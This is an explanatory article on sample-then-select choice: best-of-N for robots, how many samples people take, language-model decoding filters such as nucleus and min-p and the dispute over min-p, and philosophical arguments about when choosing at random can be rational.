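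The researchers then checked whether better selection could help by carrying out every candidate from the same starting position. One candidate succeeded from 76% of positions, and at least one of eight succeeded from 86%, so a perfect selector could do no better than 86%. If each candidate had succeeded independently with probability 0.76 from every position, at least one of the eight would almost always have worked. But the eight were mostly small variations on one approach, so they tended to fail together where that approach was blocked. When they had the robot generate each candidate from a different learned plan, it completed 69.9% of the five-task chains, compared with at most 64.9% for eight ordinary samples. Four candidates from different plans covered more starting positions than eight from the same plan.

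### When each sample takes time

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) asked in *One and Done?* how many samples a person should take if thinking delays acting. A sample in their model is a possible state of the world, not a candidate action. For example, a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel imagines today's possible traffic one or more times, then takes the route that is faster most often.

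Suppose the better route is the right one with probability p, and the driver has no idea where p lies between 0.5 and 1. A blind guess is right 50% of the time, while a driver who knew p exactly would be right 75% of the time. Under the model, one sample raises accuracy from 50% to 66.7%, which is two thirds of the possible gain. Three samples raise it to 70% and five to 71.4%.

If the driver faces many such decisions in limited time, sampling can mean making fewer of them. When sampling and acting take one second each, 100 seconds allow 100 guesses, of which about 50 will be right. Taking one sample per decision leaves time for only 50 decisions, so the driver couldn't do better even with perfect accuracy. Sampling helps when it is quick compared with acting. With the percentages above and no penalty for mistakes, guessing is best until acting takes three times as long as sampling, and one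 sample is then best until acting takes 39 times as long. If a mistake loses as much as a right answer gains, one sample is best until acting takes nine times as long as sampling.

Vul and colleagues think a ratio near 10 is reasonable for laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a possibility may take a few hundred milliseconds. They admit this is speculation. They also found that one sample was often best with as many as 32 options, although the best number of samples rose as high as 75 when each sample took very little time.

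The same reasoning applies to drawing candidate actions. Suppose acting takes as long as evaluating r candidates, and the agent earns the percentile of whatever it chooses. It earns N/(N + 1) every r + N units of time, a rate that is highest when N = √r. If acting takes as long as 25 evaluations, the agent should draw five candidates. Morris and colleagues used the same ratio in the simulation described earlier. Planning over 2 to 12 options worked best there, even though their agents drew on memory and earned values instead of percentiles.

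The case for so few samples assumes that the only drawback of taking more is the time it takes, and that the agent can use the time saved to make further decisions of the same kind. A person making a single irreversible choice has no use for that time. The model also assumes that each sample is an independent draw from the person's full beliefs, which may take a lot of thought to produce. Finally, it treats all values of p as equally likely, but extra samples help most when p is around 0.7 and hardly at all when the answer is nearly certain or nearly a coin toss.

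### Where high stakes break the argument

The model gives every right answer the same reward and every wrong answer the same penalty. Vul and colleagues use Russian roulette to show what can happen when the stakes are unequal. Five times in six, pulling the trigger does no harm and earns a little admiration. A player who imagines only one outcome has a 5/6 chance of not imagining the bullet, and may therefore decide to play. With three samples, the chance of overlooking the bullet is still 58%. It takes 26 samples to bring that chance below 1%, and many more if the disaster is rarer.

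As one remedy, Vul and colleagues suggest sampling dangerous possibilities more often than they occur. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops a similar idea, that people's tendency to remember and overweight extreme events may be a sensible use of limited time rather than simply an error. Sampling this way requires the person to know in advance which possibilities are extreme.

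People seem to sample more when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues reanalysed 25 experiments in which people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would occur. They estimated the number of samples from how consistently people chose the likelier outcome, and found that this number rose with the money at stake (a correlation of 0.61). But the researchers didn't observe sampling directly, and people may simply have tried harder or learned more when the rewards were larger.

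### Candidate numbers on robots

The same trade-off applies to robots, since a slow decision delays the arm's movement. Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, tested best-of-N with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 candidates. Their simulated robot had to pick up household objects, and it succeeded about 30% of the time before they improved it. A critic trained on the robot's own attempts scored the candidates. Success generally rose with N on all four tasks. On average it was highest at 32, but only marginally higher than at 8 or 16.

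A decision took 146 milliseconds with one candidate, 184 with four, 233 with eight, 325 with 16 and 511 with 32. Each candidate after the first added only about 12 milliseconds. The researchers used 32 in simulation, where waiting does no harm, but recommend eight as the likely better choice for a real robot.

The time could also be used to run a larger model. In a test of high-level reasoning for robots, *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that a language model with 27 billion parameters succeeded 46.7% of the time with a single answer, taking 10.2 seconds. A model a third of that size, with a separate program choosing among its answers, reached 51.1% with four candidates in 5.87 seconds and 53.6% with eight in 7.43 seconds.

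A study with only two candidates isolates the filter's contribution more cleanly than any of these comparisons. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, had a simulated robot generate two candidate movements and let a small learned critic choose between them. As a control, the robot picked one of two candidates at random. Over 600 attempts for each method, the robot succeeded 82.3% of the time with the critic, 77.5% with the random pick and 78.8% when it generated just one candidate.

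The last two figures should be equal, because a random pick from two unfiltered candidates has the same distribution as a single draw. The 1.3-point gap between them is therefore a rough guide to how much chance affects the results, and the critic's 3.5-point advantage over a single candidate looks modest by comparison. The advantage was much larger on a real robot arm, where success rose from 44.7% to 67.3% over 150 attempts with each method, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

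In simulation, the critic added 5% to the time per decision. Hsieh and colleagues also tried having GPT-6 Astra, a large general-purpose model from OpenAI, choose between the two candidates. Each decision took 7.4 seconds instead of 0.7, and the robot did not succeed more often than with the small critic.

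## How language models pick the next word from a shortlist

The most widely used sample-then-select procedure runs inside language models. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, usually by trimming the list of possible tokens and drawing at random from those that remain. The probability of each token is used both to propose it and to score it, whereas a robot with a critic gets its proposals and scores from separate programs.

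### From numbers to a draw

The model processes the text so far and gives a number called a *logit* to every token in its vocabulary, which usually contains tens of thousands of tokens. The softmax rule then turns the logits into probabilities, each proportional to the exponential of the logit divided by the temperature, T. Next, the program drops some of the tokens and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. It draws one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

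A temperature of 1 leaves the model's learned probabilities as they are. Any other temperature raises each of them to the power 1/T and rescales. Suppose a model has to continue "The soup was" and knows only five words:

| Word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 73.1% | 50% | 35.1% |
| cold | 16.9% | 24% | 24.3% |
| salty | 8.5% | 17% | 20.5% |
| ready | 1.4% | 7% | 13.1% |
| purple | 0.1% | 2% | 7.0% |

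A 2% chance of drawing "purple" matters because the model draws again for every word. If each draw has a 2% chance of producing nonsense, a 200-word passage has a 98% chance of containing some, and the model then continues from it. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) reported that sampling from the full distribution of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released that year, produced incoherent text. They blamed the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of words that are each improbable but together come up too often. Lowering the temperature makes these words less likely but still possible.

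### Three ways to cut the list

*Top-k* sampling keeps the k likeliest words. *Nucleus* sampling, also called top-p, goes down the list from the likeliest word and stops as soon as the words it has kept add up to a probability of at least p. *Min-p* sampling keeps every word whose probability is at least a set fraction of the likeliest word's. With k = 2, p = 0.9 and a min-p fraction of 0.1, the filters do this to the soup example at temperature 1:

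| Word | Before | Top-k | Nucleus | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 50% | 67.6% | 54.9% | 51.0% |
| cold | 24% | 32.4% | 26.4% | 24.5% |
| salty | 17% | – | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| ready | 7% | – | – | 7.1% |
| purple | 2% | – | – | – |

The nucleus stops at "salty" because 50, 24 and 17 add up to 91. Min-p keeps everything above 5%, a tenth of the 50% for "hot". (A k of 2 is unusually small. Values from 10 to 200 are more typical.)

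The order changes when the model gives its top word a higher probability. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced min-p, gives an example in which the top five words have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. With the same settings, top-k still keeps two words and the nucleus still keeps three, but min-p keeps only the first because its cutoff is now 8%.

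Holtzman and colleagues proposed the nucleus because no single shortlist size k suits every position in a text. When hundreds of words would fit, a small k makes the text bland, and when only one or two would fit, a large k lets in words that don't belong.

Nucleus sampling is almost exactly a quantilizer with q = p that scores each word by the model's own probability. It differs slightly because it keeps all the probability of the word that straddles the cut-off. At p = 0.9, no word becomes more than 1.11 times as likely as before, so the filter is much milder than best-of-10 or a draw from the top tenth.

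Programs often apply the temperature before the filter, so the temperature can change which words the filter keeps. At T = 2, the nucleus in the soup example keeps four words, and min-p keeps all five, including "purple". Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 keeps a word if its original probability was at least 0.1^T times the top word's, which is a tenth of it at T = 1 and a thousandth at T = 3. Top-k keeps the same words at any temperature, but a higher temperature makes their probabilities more equal. Ding, Li and colleagues describe all three filters as extremely sensitive to temperature in *Min-k Sampling*, and propose one that works on the logits instead.

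### Why not take the likeliest word?

*Greedy decoding* always takes the most likely word, and sampling approaches it as the temperature goes to zero. *Beam search* also looks for probable text, but searches more thoroughly by keeping several partial texts and extending the most probable ones. Holtzman and colleagues used beam search to have GPT-2 continue a story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and it soon got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university.

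More searching doesn't fix the repetition, because repetitive text is more probable according to the model. When Holtzman and colleagues measured the probability of a repeated phrase, it rose with each repetition for most phrases they tried, even random ones. By contrast, human writing has improbable words scattered among the probable ones. The model generally assigns well-formed text a high probability, but the most probable text is often generic and awkward.

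Repetition was less of a problem in translation, where the source text tightly constrains the output. On short problems, greedy decoding can even work better than sampling. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the model Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.9% of a set of school maths problems with greedy decoding and 75.2% when it sampled at temperature 1 without a filter.

Looping became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran several open models on problems from a high-school maths contest. They counted a response as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion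 looped in 37%. Another small model looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model whose outputs it had learned from. That small model looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

Pipis and colleagues attribute part of this to what a small model fails to learn. Suppose that at some point in a proof, 70% of the training examples take the correct next step and 30% restate an earlier fact. A model that hasn't learned which of five possible steps is correct will spread the 70% over all five, giving each 14%. Restating is easy to learn and keeps its 30%, so it is now the most likely option. Under greedy decoding, the model restates the fact, which leaves it in much the same position, so it restates the fact again. Random draws let it leave the loop, but it picks the correct step only 14% of the time. This fits their results with real models.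 A higher temperature, which they call a stopgap, removed most of the loops, but the small models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

Loops can reduce accuracy a lot. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reports that a small reasoning model solved 61.7% of a set of maths problems with greedy decoding and 73.3% at a temperature of 0.6, because greedy responses often looped or hit the length limit. Model providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). The measurements here come from fairly small open models, and larger ones loop less. Pipis and colleagues suspect that any model will loop on a hard enough problem, but they haven't tested this.

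### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues designed min-p for high temperatures. In one of their examples, the model predicts the next word of a sentence that describes a rainbow as the result of the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The model gave "light" a probability of 98.3%, which fell to 34.4% at a temperature of 3. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9 raised it only to 38.2%, while min-p raised it to 80.9%.

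Their benchmark results follow the same pattern. On school maths problems, the model Mistral 7B scored about the same with either filter at a temperature of 0.7 (36.1% with the nucleus, 35.2% with min-p). At 1.5, its score fell to 0.7% with the nucleus and 18.4% with min-p. But the same model scored 39.4% with greedy decoding, so someone who wanted correct answers would have no reason to choose the higher temperature. On a set of graduate-level science questions at a temperature of 2, min-p scored 26.3% and the nucleus 6.5%, but those questions have four options each, so guessing would score about 25%.

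The min-p paper also reports that min-p scored consistently higher than nucleus sampling when 54 people rated stories for quality and diversity on a scale of 1 to 10. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the data and found that the original paper had left out a third of the ratings, those for plain sampling with no filter. They ran twelve tests, comparing min-p with each alternative on quality and on diversity at three temperatures. Five favoured min-p at the usual 5% level, but only one remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The original analysis had pooled all the conditions, including one with the nucleus set to 0.1. At that setting the nucleus is a single word whenever the top word has a probability of 10% or more,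 so it is close to greedy decoding, and people found the stories alike.

Schaeffer and colleagues then reran the maths benchmark on nine models, each with and without the training that follows pre-training. They tried four sampling methods, 31 temperatures and six settings for each filter, which took about 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips. A method with more settings to try is more likely to get a high score by luck, so they compared each method's best result from the same number of settings. Min-p matched the other methods or did worse. In a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), Schaeffer reported that the choice of method made little difference for 15 of the 18 versions, and that nucleus sampling did better on the other three. In a rerun with a different prompt format, min-p did better on two models. This was one benchmark, and Schaeffer and colleagues say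 more research is needed before concluding that all the methods are equivalent.

Nguyen and colleagues added the missing ratings, withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, and ran a second study with people. They argued that the first study had hidden most of the difference between methods because its software applied the temperature after the filter. With the temperature applied first, min-p scored 5.80 for quality at a temperature of 3, and the nucleus scored 1.23. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that min-p scored higher than the alternatives only at settings where it did worse than it had at milder ones. They also disputed the figure most favourable to min-p, a diversity score of 7.80 at a temperature of 2, and recalculated it as 5.80 from the published data.

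The two sides agree that min-p keeps text coherent at temperatures where nucleus sampling fails, but there is still no clear reason to use temperatures that high. In the second study, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 with a min-p fraction of 0.1 changed quality from 7.57 to 7.50 and diversity from 6.97 to 7.10, both well within the margin of error. At temperatures up to 1, the choice of filter seems to matter little. Even *p-less Sampling* (2025), which promotes a rival filter, found nearly identical diversity for every method in that range, between 0.62 and 0.64 on its measure.

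The dispute is still open. In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) raises similar objections to the evidence for p-less sampling and writes that conferences have rejected the min-p critique several times.

### Plausible words and good decisions

All these filters rank words by the probability the model assigns them. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proved that discarding words below some probability threshold can guarantee that every word the model draws has a nonzero true probability, meaning that it could really occur in that place. This guarantee is useful against gibberish, but it doesn't rule out false statements, bad advice or losing chess moves, because people write those too.

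Suppose a software agent is tidying a folder, and its next word will be a command. The model gives "archive" a probability of 45% and "delete" 40%. Both are normal things to do with old files, so nucleus sampling and min-p keep both at the settings above, as does top-k with k = 2. If nobody has a copy of the files, deleting them would lose them permanently, but none of these filters takes that into account.

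The filter can also remove the best option. If a common mistake has a probability of 60% and the correct answer 5%, min-p with a fraction of 0.1 sets the cutoff at 6% and removes the correct answer. Training can make good answers more probable, and so more likely to pass, but the filter itself uses only probability. To choose by quality, a program needs a different score, usually one for whole answers, as in best-of-N.

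### One good answer or many different ones

Variety helps when a program draws several answers and checks them. With greedy decoding, a model that gets a question wrong will give the same wrong answer in a hundred tries, but at a higher temperature it may get it right once. Researchers measure this with *pass@K*, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct.

The best temperature often rises with K, the number of attempts. For Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, it was about 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. The usual explanation, that more attempts reward more diversity, is incomplete, as Jeong (2026) shows in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* If one attempt at a given question succeeds with probability P, then at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − P)^K, so the temperature that maximizes P is also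 best for every K. The best temperature for a whole test can change with K only because the test contains different questions, some of which do better at higher temperatures and some worse.

In one of Jeong's examples, half the questions are easy and half are hard. At temperature T, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.60 − 0.30T on an easy question and 0.25 + 0.15T on a hard one. The best temperature for a single attempt is 0, which gives an average success rate of 42.5%. For ten attempts, the best temperature is about 0.67, because the easy questions are nearly certain to be solved at any temperature and the hard ones benefit from a higher one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.67 increases success over ten attempts from 97.2% to 99.0%, but lowers success on a single attempt to 37.5%. Jeong also constructs a case in which the best temperature falls as the number of attempts grows.

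In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four language models on coding, maths and what fictional characters believe about one another's beliefs. They typically drew 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Almost every question had a single best temperature. The models solved some questions every time at temperature zero and less reliably as the temperature rose. They never solved others at zero, and their success rate on those peaked at some positive temperature and then fell.

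Since questions differ, a program might spread its attempts over several temperatures. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible spread, which beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of K, the number of attempts. Most of that advantage disappeared once they let the single temperature depend on K, because the model solves very easy questions and fails very hard ones whatever the temperature. By their formula, with ten attempts, the questions that matter most are those the model gets right between about 2% and 27% of the time.

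A higher temperature doesn't always help, even with many attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports results for a model with 4 billion parameters on 120 contest maths problems, with 256 attempts at each. The model solved 58.3% at a temperature of 0.4, 61.4% at 0.6 and 59.1% at 0.8. The differences amount to only three or four problems.

Pass@K also assumes there is a way to identify the correct answer, such as running tests on a computer program. Without one, the agent has to pick one of its K answers at random, which is no better than making a single attempt. In Jeong's example, an agent that raised the temperature to 0.67 for variety and then picked at random would be right 37.5% of the time, compared with 42.5% at temperature zero.

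## Can it be rational to choose at random?

If an agent can't check its answers, picking the one it thinks is most likely to be right does at least as well, by its own estimates, as picking one at random. Decision theorists extend this point to all choices and conclude that a rational agent never needs to randomize. Anyone who defends making the final choice at random has to show which of their assumptions is wrong.

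### The argument against randomizing

The argument comes from Bayesian decision theory, in which an agent assigns probabilities to whatever it is unsure about. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, sets it out and examines what it assumes:

1. The agent has a probability for each state the world might be in.
2. It values an action by its expected utility, which is how good the result would be in each state, weighted by the probability of that state.
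3. The choice doesn't affect the state, and an action is worth the same whether the agent chose it deliberately or by flipping a coin.
4. Expected utility is linear in mixtures, so a random mixture of actions is worth the average of what those actions are worth, weighted by the chance of each.

If a mixture δ picks action *a* with probability δ(*a*), then

EU(δ) = Σₐ δ(*a*) · EU(*a*).

The expected value of a random choice is a weighted average of the values of the actions that might be picked, so it can't exceed the value of the best one. It equals that value only if all those actions are equally good.

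Icard's example is a driver at a stop sign on an empty road. There is a 10% chance that a patrol officer is watching. The driver would lose 20 from a ticket and 1.1 in time, fuel and wear from stopping. Driving through loses 2 on average, so the driver should stop. Letting a fair coin decide loses 1.55 on average, which is better than driving through but worse than stopping.

The argument applies to expected utilities, so a score whose errors cluster among the top-ranked options needs separate treatment.

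### Opponents who can predict the choice

In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each put down a coin. Ann wins both coins if they match, and Bob wins both if they don't. If Bob can predict Ann's reasoning, she loses whichever side she chooses. If she flips her coin, she breaks even on average whatever he does. When both players flip, neither can gain by changing strategy, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Zollman (2020) explains in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that the game has no such equilibrium unless the players can randomize.

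Bayesians reply that Ann should treat Bob's move like any other uncertain event. If she thinks he will show heads with probability 0.6, then showing heads earns her 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 coins per round on average, while flipping earns her zero. If she thinks he is equally likely to show either side, every choice, including flipping, earns her zero on average.

This reply depends on the third premise, that the choice doesn't affect the state. Suppose Bob finds out Ann's strategy before he moves, but not how her coin will land. Her choice of strategy then changes what he does, and flipping is strictly better than choosing a side. If Bob is merely good at guessing, the problem is milder. When Ann notices that she is leaning towards heads, she has some reason to think he has anticipated it, so her probabilities shift as she deliberates.

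Zollman gives a similar example from poker. Whenever the professional player Annie Duke changed her play, her opponent Erik Seidel adapted faster than she did. She switched to a strategy that limited her losses whatever he did, and beat him.

Zollman points out, however, that Ann benefits from Bob's uncertainty about her move, and her own uncertainty is only a side effect. If she could choose heads in a way he couldn't predict, she wouldn't need the flip. In 1949 the mathematicians Richard Bellman and David Blackwell showed how a poker player can do this. In a simplified version of their game, each player puts in $1 and gets a card with a number between 0 and 1. One player's card is face up. The other player, whose card is hidden, can bet $2 or nothing.

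If the visible card is 0.5, the player with the hidden card should always bet when that card is higher and bluff half the time when it is lower. The player could flip a coin to decide when to bluff, or could bluff on every card below 0.25 and never on cards between 0.25 and 0.5. The second method is a fixed rule, but the player bluffs exactly as often and is just as hard to read.

### Too little time or information

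A footballer taking a penalty has a fraction of a second to decide and no reliable way to outguess the goalkeeper. Picking a side at random guarantees at least an even chance that the goalkeeper won't dive that way. Icard draws from cases like this the general principle that an agent with no more time to think should take whatever option currently looks best, even if it involves randomizing. He doesn't consider the principle deep, and it doesn't refute the Bayesian argument, since an agent with more time might have found a better fixed choice. The physicist E. T. Jaynes held that there is always a better method without randomness for anyone willing to think harder.

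An agent may also lack a single probability even after careful thought. Zollman imagines a traveller choosing between a short layover and a long one. Flights on her route are usually delayed 20% of the time, but bad weather could raise that to 70%, and she can't say where in that range today's flight falls. Suppose the short layover is worth 1 to her if there is no delay and 0 if a delay makes her miss her connection. The long layover is worth 0.8 if there is a delay and 0.2 if there isn't.

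| Choice | Expected value at 20% | Expected value at 70% | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short layover | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Long layover | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Fair coin | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

A cautious traveller might choose the option with the best worst case, a rule that economists call Γ-maximin. She would then strictly prefer tossing the coin to choosing either trip. The toss is a hedge, because the two trips do badly at opposite ends of the range.

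She is satisfied only until the coin lands. If the result is the short layover, her worst case drops from 0.46 to 0.30, and she wishes she had simply booked the long one. Zollman finds the same problem in every theory that lets an agent strictly prefer a mixture to one of the options in it. Such an agent would rather not learn how the coin landed, and if it does learn, it wants to flip again. This can't happen in ordinary Bayesian theory, because the agent flips only when it doesn't mind which option it gets.

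This problem can affect the final draw from a shortlist. An agent that still ranks the shortlisted options and is free to draw again will keep drawing until its favourite comes up, which amounts to maximizing. A program can avoid this by acting automatically on the first draw, while a person has to stick to the result.

### Too little memory

Icard's second reason to randomize applies even to an agent with unlimited time to think, provided its memory is limited. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 90% of the time. The agent watches the flips and keeps a running guess about which kind it is. It has only two mental states, one for each guess, so it can't count the tails.

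Without randomness, the agent's best strategy is to guess 99% until it first sees tails, then switch permanently to 90%. This works for a while, but even a 99% coin eventually lands tails, and the agent can never switch back. It is right about 68% of the time after 100 flips, 57% after 200, and hardly more often than chance by 500.

The remedy is to let the agent occasionally return to its first guess. When it is guessing 90% and sees heads, it switches back with a probability of about 0.03. If the coin is the 99% kind, the agent has a 1% chance per flip of leaving the correct guess and about a 3.3% chance per flip of returning to it, so in the long run it is right 3.3/(1 + 3.3), or about 77%, of the time. The same calculation gives 77% for the 90% coin.

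Making a new random choice at each step helps because it produces behaviour that no fixed two-state rule, or mixture of such rules, can produce. The linearity argument therefore doesn't apply here. An agent that instead picks one of the fixed rules at random before starting still ends up close to chance.

The stop signs show the same thing. Suppose the driver will pass 35 of them, and each stop causes more wear than the last, so that stopping K times costs 1.1^K in total. The best plan is to stop at 32 and drive through three, but a driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow it. Icard suggests driving through each sign with probability 0.1. With his figures, the expected costs are:

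| Rule | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stop 32 times and drive through three (needs memory) | 27.1 |
| Drive through each sign with probability 0.1 | 27.4 |
| Always stop | 28.1 |
| Choose once at the start: 90% always stop, 10% never stop | 32.3 |
| Never stop | 70 |

Randomizing at each sign saves only about 2% compared with always stopping, but it recovers most of what the driver loses by having no memory.

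Zollman, who is otherwise sceptical, calls a similar case perhaps the strongest argument for randomizing. A professor driving home has to turn after the second of two identical barns, but when she sees a barn, she can't remember whether she has already passed one. Getting home is worth 3, turning too early 0, and missing both turns 1. She gets 0 if she always turns and 1 if she never does. Turning with probability 1/4 at each barn gives her 9/8 on average.

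Zollman objects that she will abandon this plan on the road. When she sees a barn, the chance that it is the second one is 3/7, so turning at once is worth 3 × 3/7 = 9/7, which looks better than 9/8. But keeping to the plan is now also worth 9/7, because she has a 4/7 chance of being at the first barn, where the plan is worth 9/8, and a 3/7 chance of being at the second, where it is worth 3/2. As long as she expects to follow the plan at the other barn, she has no reason to depart from it at this one.

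Random numbers can also save memory when the task is to estimate something. Icard imagines a restaurant owner who wants to know how many different people came in over a year but can't keep a list. The owner can use a rule that gives each customer a random number between 0 and 1, always the same number for the same person. The owner then only has to remember the lowest number so far, which repeat visits don't change. With n different customers, the lowest number is on average 1/(n + 1), so dividing 1 by it gives a rough estimate of n. No method without randomness that uses so little memory can come close to the right count for every possible sequence of visits.

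Pigeons may randomize for similar reasons. In a 1993 experiment, they earned food for pecking left and right keys in balanced sequences. When only single pecks or pairs had to balance, they learned fixed patterns such as left, left, right, right. When all eight sequences of three pecks had to balance, the shortest fixed pattern that worked was eight pecks long, and no pigeon learned it. Nearly all pecked in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from chance. Icard notes that the long pattern is also hard to discover, so memory may not be the whole explanation.

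These results assume that generating random numbers takes no memory. A computer usually generates them with a program that takes up memory, and an agent that keeps a log of its actions could consult the log instead of randomizing. The memory argument is therefore stronger for animals and very simple devices than for most software agents. It also applies only to repeated decisions, so it gives no reason to randomize a single choice from a shortlist.

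### When the options tie

A shopper who wants one of two identical tins of soup has no reason to take the left one rather than the right. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called taking one anyway *picking*, and used *choosing* only for taking an option because one prefers it. They disagreed with Montaigne, who doubted that true ties exist because he thought some slight difference would always attract us.

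The Bayesian argument allows a coin flip in a tie but gives no reason to prefer one. Zollman reports the observation that the coin doesn't simplify the problem, because the shopper must now choose among two tins and an unlimited number of weighted coins, all equally good. There is also a regress, which Shao (2025) discusses in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*. Before flipping, the shopper has to pick a coin and decide which tin is heads. If the shopper can make those choices without a coin, the same method would have settled the original question.

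For a sample-then-select procedure, near-ties matter more than exact ones. If the options on a shortlist have expected values between 9.8 and 10, picking at random loses at most 0.2, and the effort of finding the best option may outweigh that loss. Shao's example is an exam candidate who rules out the obviously wrong answers to a difficult question, guesses among the rest and moves on. This is a reason to stop deliberating but not specifically to choose at random, since the candidate could also stop by taking the first remaining answer.

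Shao thinks a coin's one advantage over other arbitrary methods is that people regret its results less. Suppose you half-remember two restaurants, A and B. One is worth 10 to you and the other 5, and you are 51% sure that A is the better one. Going to A is worth 7.55 on average, and flipping a coin is worth 7.5. If being able to blame the coin for a bad meal reduces your expected regret by more than 0.05, flipping is the better choice.

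This contradicts the second half of premise 3, that an action is worth the same however the agent came to choose it. Once the value of a coin flip includes the relief it brings, flipping is consistent with the Bayesian argument, though a program that feels no regret gets no such benefit. Shao gives reasons to expect less regret but doesn't measure how much less, and admits that the effect may vanish for someone who flips the coin in order to maximize.

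### Does a random draw give up control?

Many people object to random choice because it seems to hand the decision to something else. Shao recalls a New York judge who flipped a coin to choose between a 20-day and a 30-day jail sentence. Critics attacked the coin flip, not the length of the sentence. Icard accepts that an agent who randomizes gives up some authorship of the act, and perhaps some responsibility for it.

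Shao replies that the person with the coin still decides whether to flip it, what each side stands for and what the odds are. When the Batman villain Harvey Dent flips a coin to decide whether to kill someone, we blame Dent. An agent choosing from a shortlist has more control than Dent does, because it has already rejected every option it considers unacceptable. The agent can explain why each option was on the list, but not why it chose one over another. This is a real loss when it owes someone an explanation, such as a prisoner who can fairly ask why the sentence was 30 days rather than 20.

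In a 1978 essay on free will, the philosopher Daniel Dennett described a model that puts chance earlier in the decision. He was considering what could satisfy people who believe that free choices can't be fully determined by what came before. In his model, a partly random process brings considerations to mind, and the person dismisses the irrelevant ones and reasons from the rest to a decision. Someone weighing a job offer may or may not think of the long commute, but they still decide by reasoning from the considerations that occur to them. When chance instead makes the final choice, people can object that luck decided rather than the person.

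Best-of-N has the same structure as Dennett's model, except that it generates options instead of considerations. A final draw from a shortlist puts chance in the final choice, where Dennett excluded it. But moving chance to the generating step doesn't always reduce its influence on the result. As the earlier comparison showed, best-of-10 often picks an option outside the top tenth of the proposals, while a draw from the top tenth never does. The advantage of Dennett's arrangement is that the agent has a reason to prefer its choice to every other option it considered. Whether that matters more than reliably getting an option from the top tenth depends on who is affected by the result.

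### Do people randomize on purpose?

People often give different answers when they face the same choice twice, perhaps because they changed their minds or made a mistake. To find out whether they sometimes do it deliberately, Agranov and Ortoleva gave 80 students repeated choices between pairs of lotteries in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015). In one of the harder pairs, the first lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal probability, and the second paid 32, 45 or 56, with 45 twice as likely as either of the others. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

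In the first part of the experiment, the repetitions were far apart and the students didn't know about them. 90% of the students gave different answers to at least one repeated question. In a later part, they saw each question three times in a row and knew that they would. Even so, 71% switched on at least one question. The experiment paid out on only one randomly selected round from these two parts, so a student who chose the first lottery twice and the second once was in effect giving the first a two-thirds chance of being played if one of those three rounds was selected.

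Nearly all the switching was on hard questions. When the repetitions of a question came in a row, only 6% of students switched on an easy one, and nobody did when one lottery paid more on every roll of the die. The students took a median of seven seconds to answer a hard question the first time and two seconds for each repetition, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. This suggests that they formed a plan and then carried it out. Two independent readers classified the explanations given by students who switched. Among the students whose explanations both readers classified the same way, 79% said they had switched on purpose. Most of those mentioned hedging or variety.

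For some questions in the first part, the students could also pay one token to have the computer flip a coin between the lotteries, and 29% did so at least once. Someone who maximizes expected utility would never pay for this.

Agranov and Ortoleva then ran three short follow-ups, each with a single question repeated three times:

| Question | Participants | Gave different answers |
|---|---|---|
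| Lotteries with ten times the stakes | 26 | 50% |
| Money now or in two weeks | 47 | 34% |
| Dividing money among three people | 57 | 42% |

Telling people that a question will come up three times might encourage them to vary their answers. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that the results also fit a theory in which people's tastes shift from moment to moment. The paid coin flips are harder to explain in these ways, but far fewer students chose them. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) reversed the costs, charging people a small fee to choose a particular option but nothing to let a computer choose at random. Most people randomized at least some of the time. This is weaker evidence of a taste for randomness, because anyone close to indifferent would let the computer choose to save the fee.

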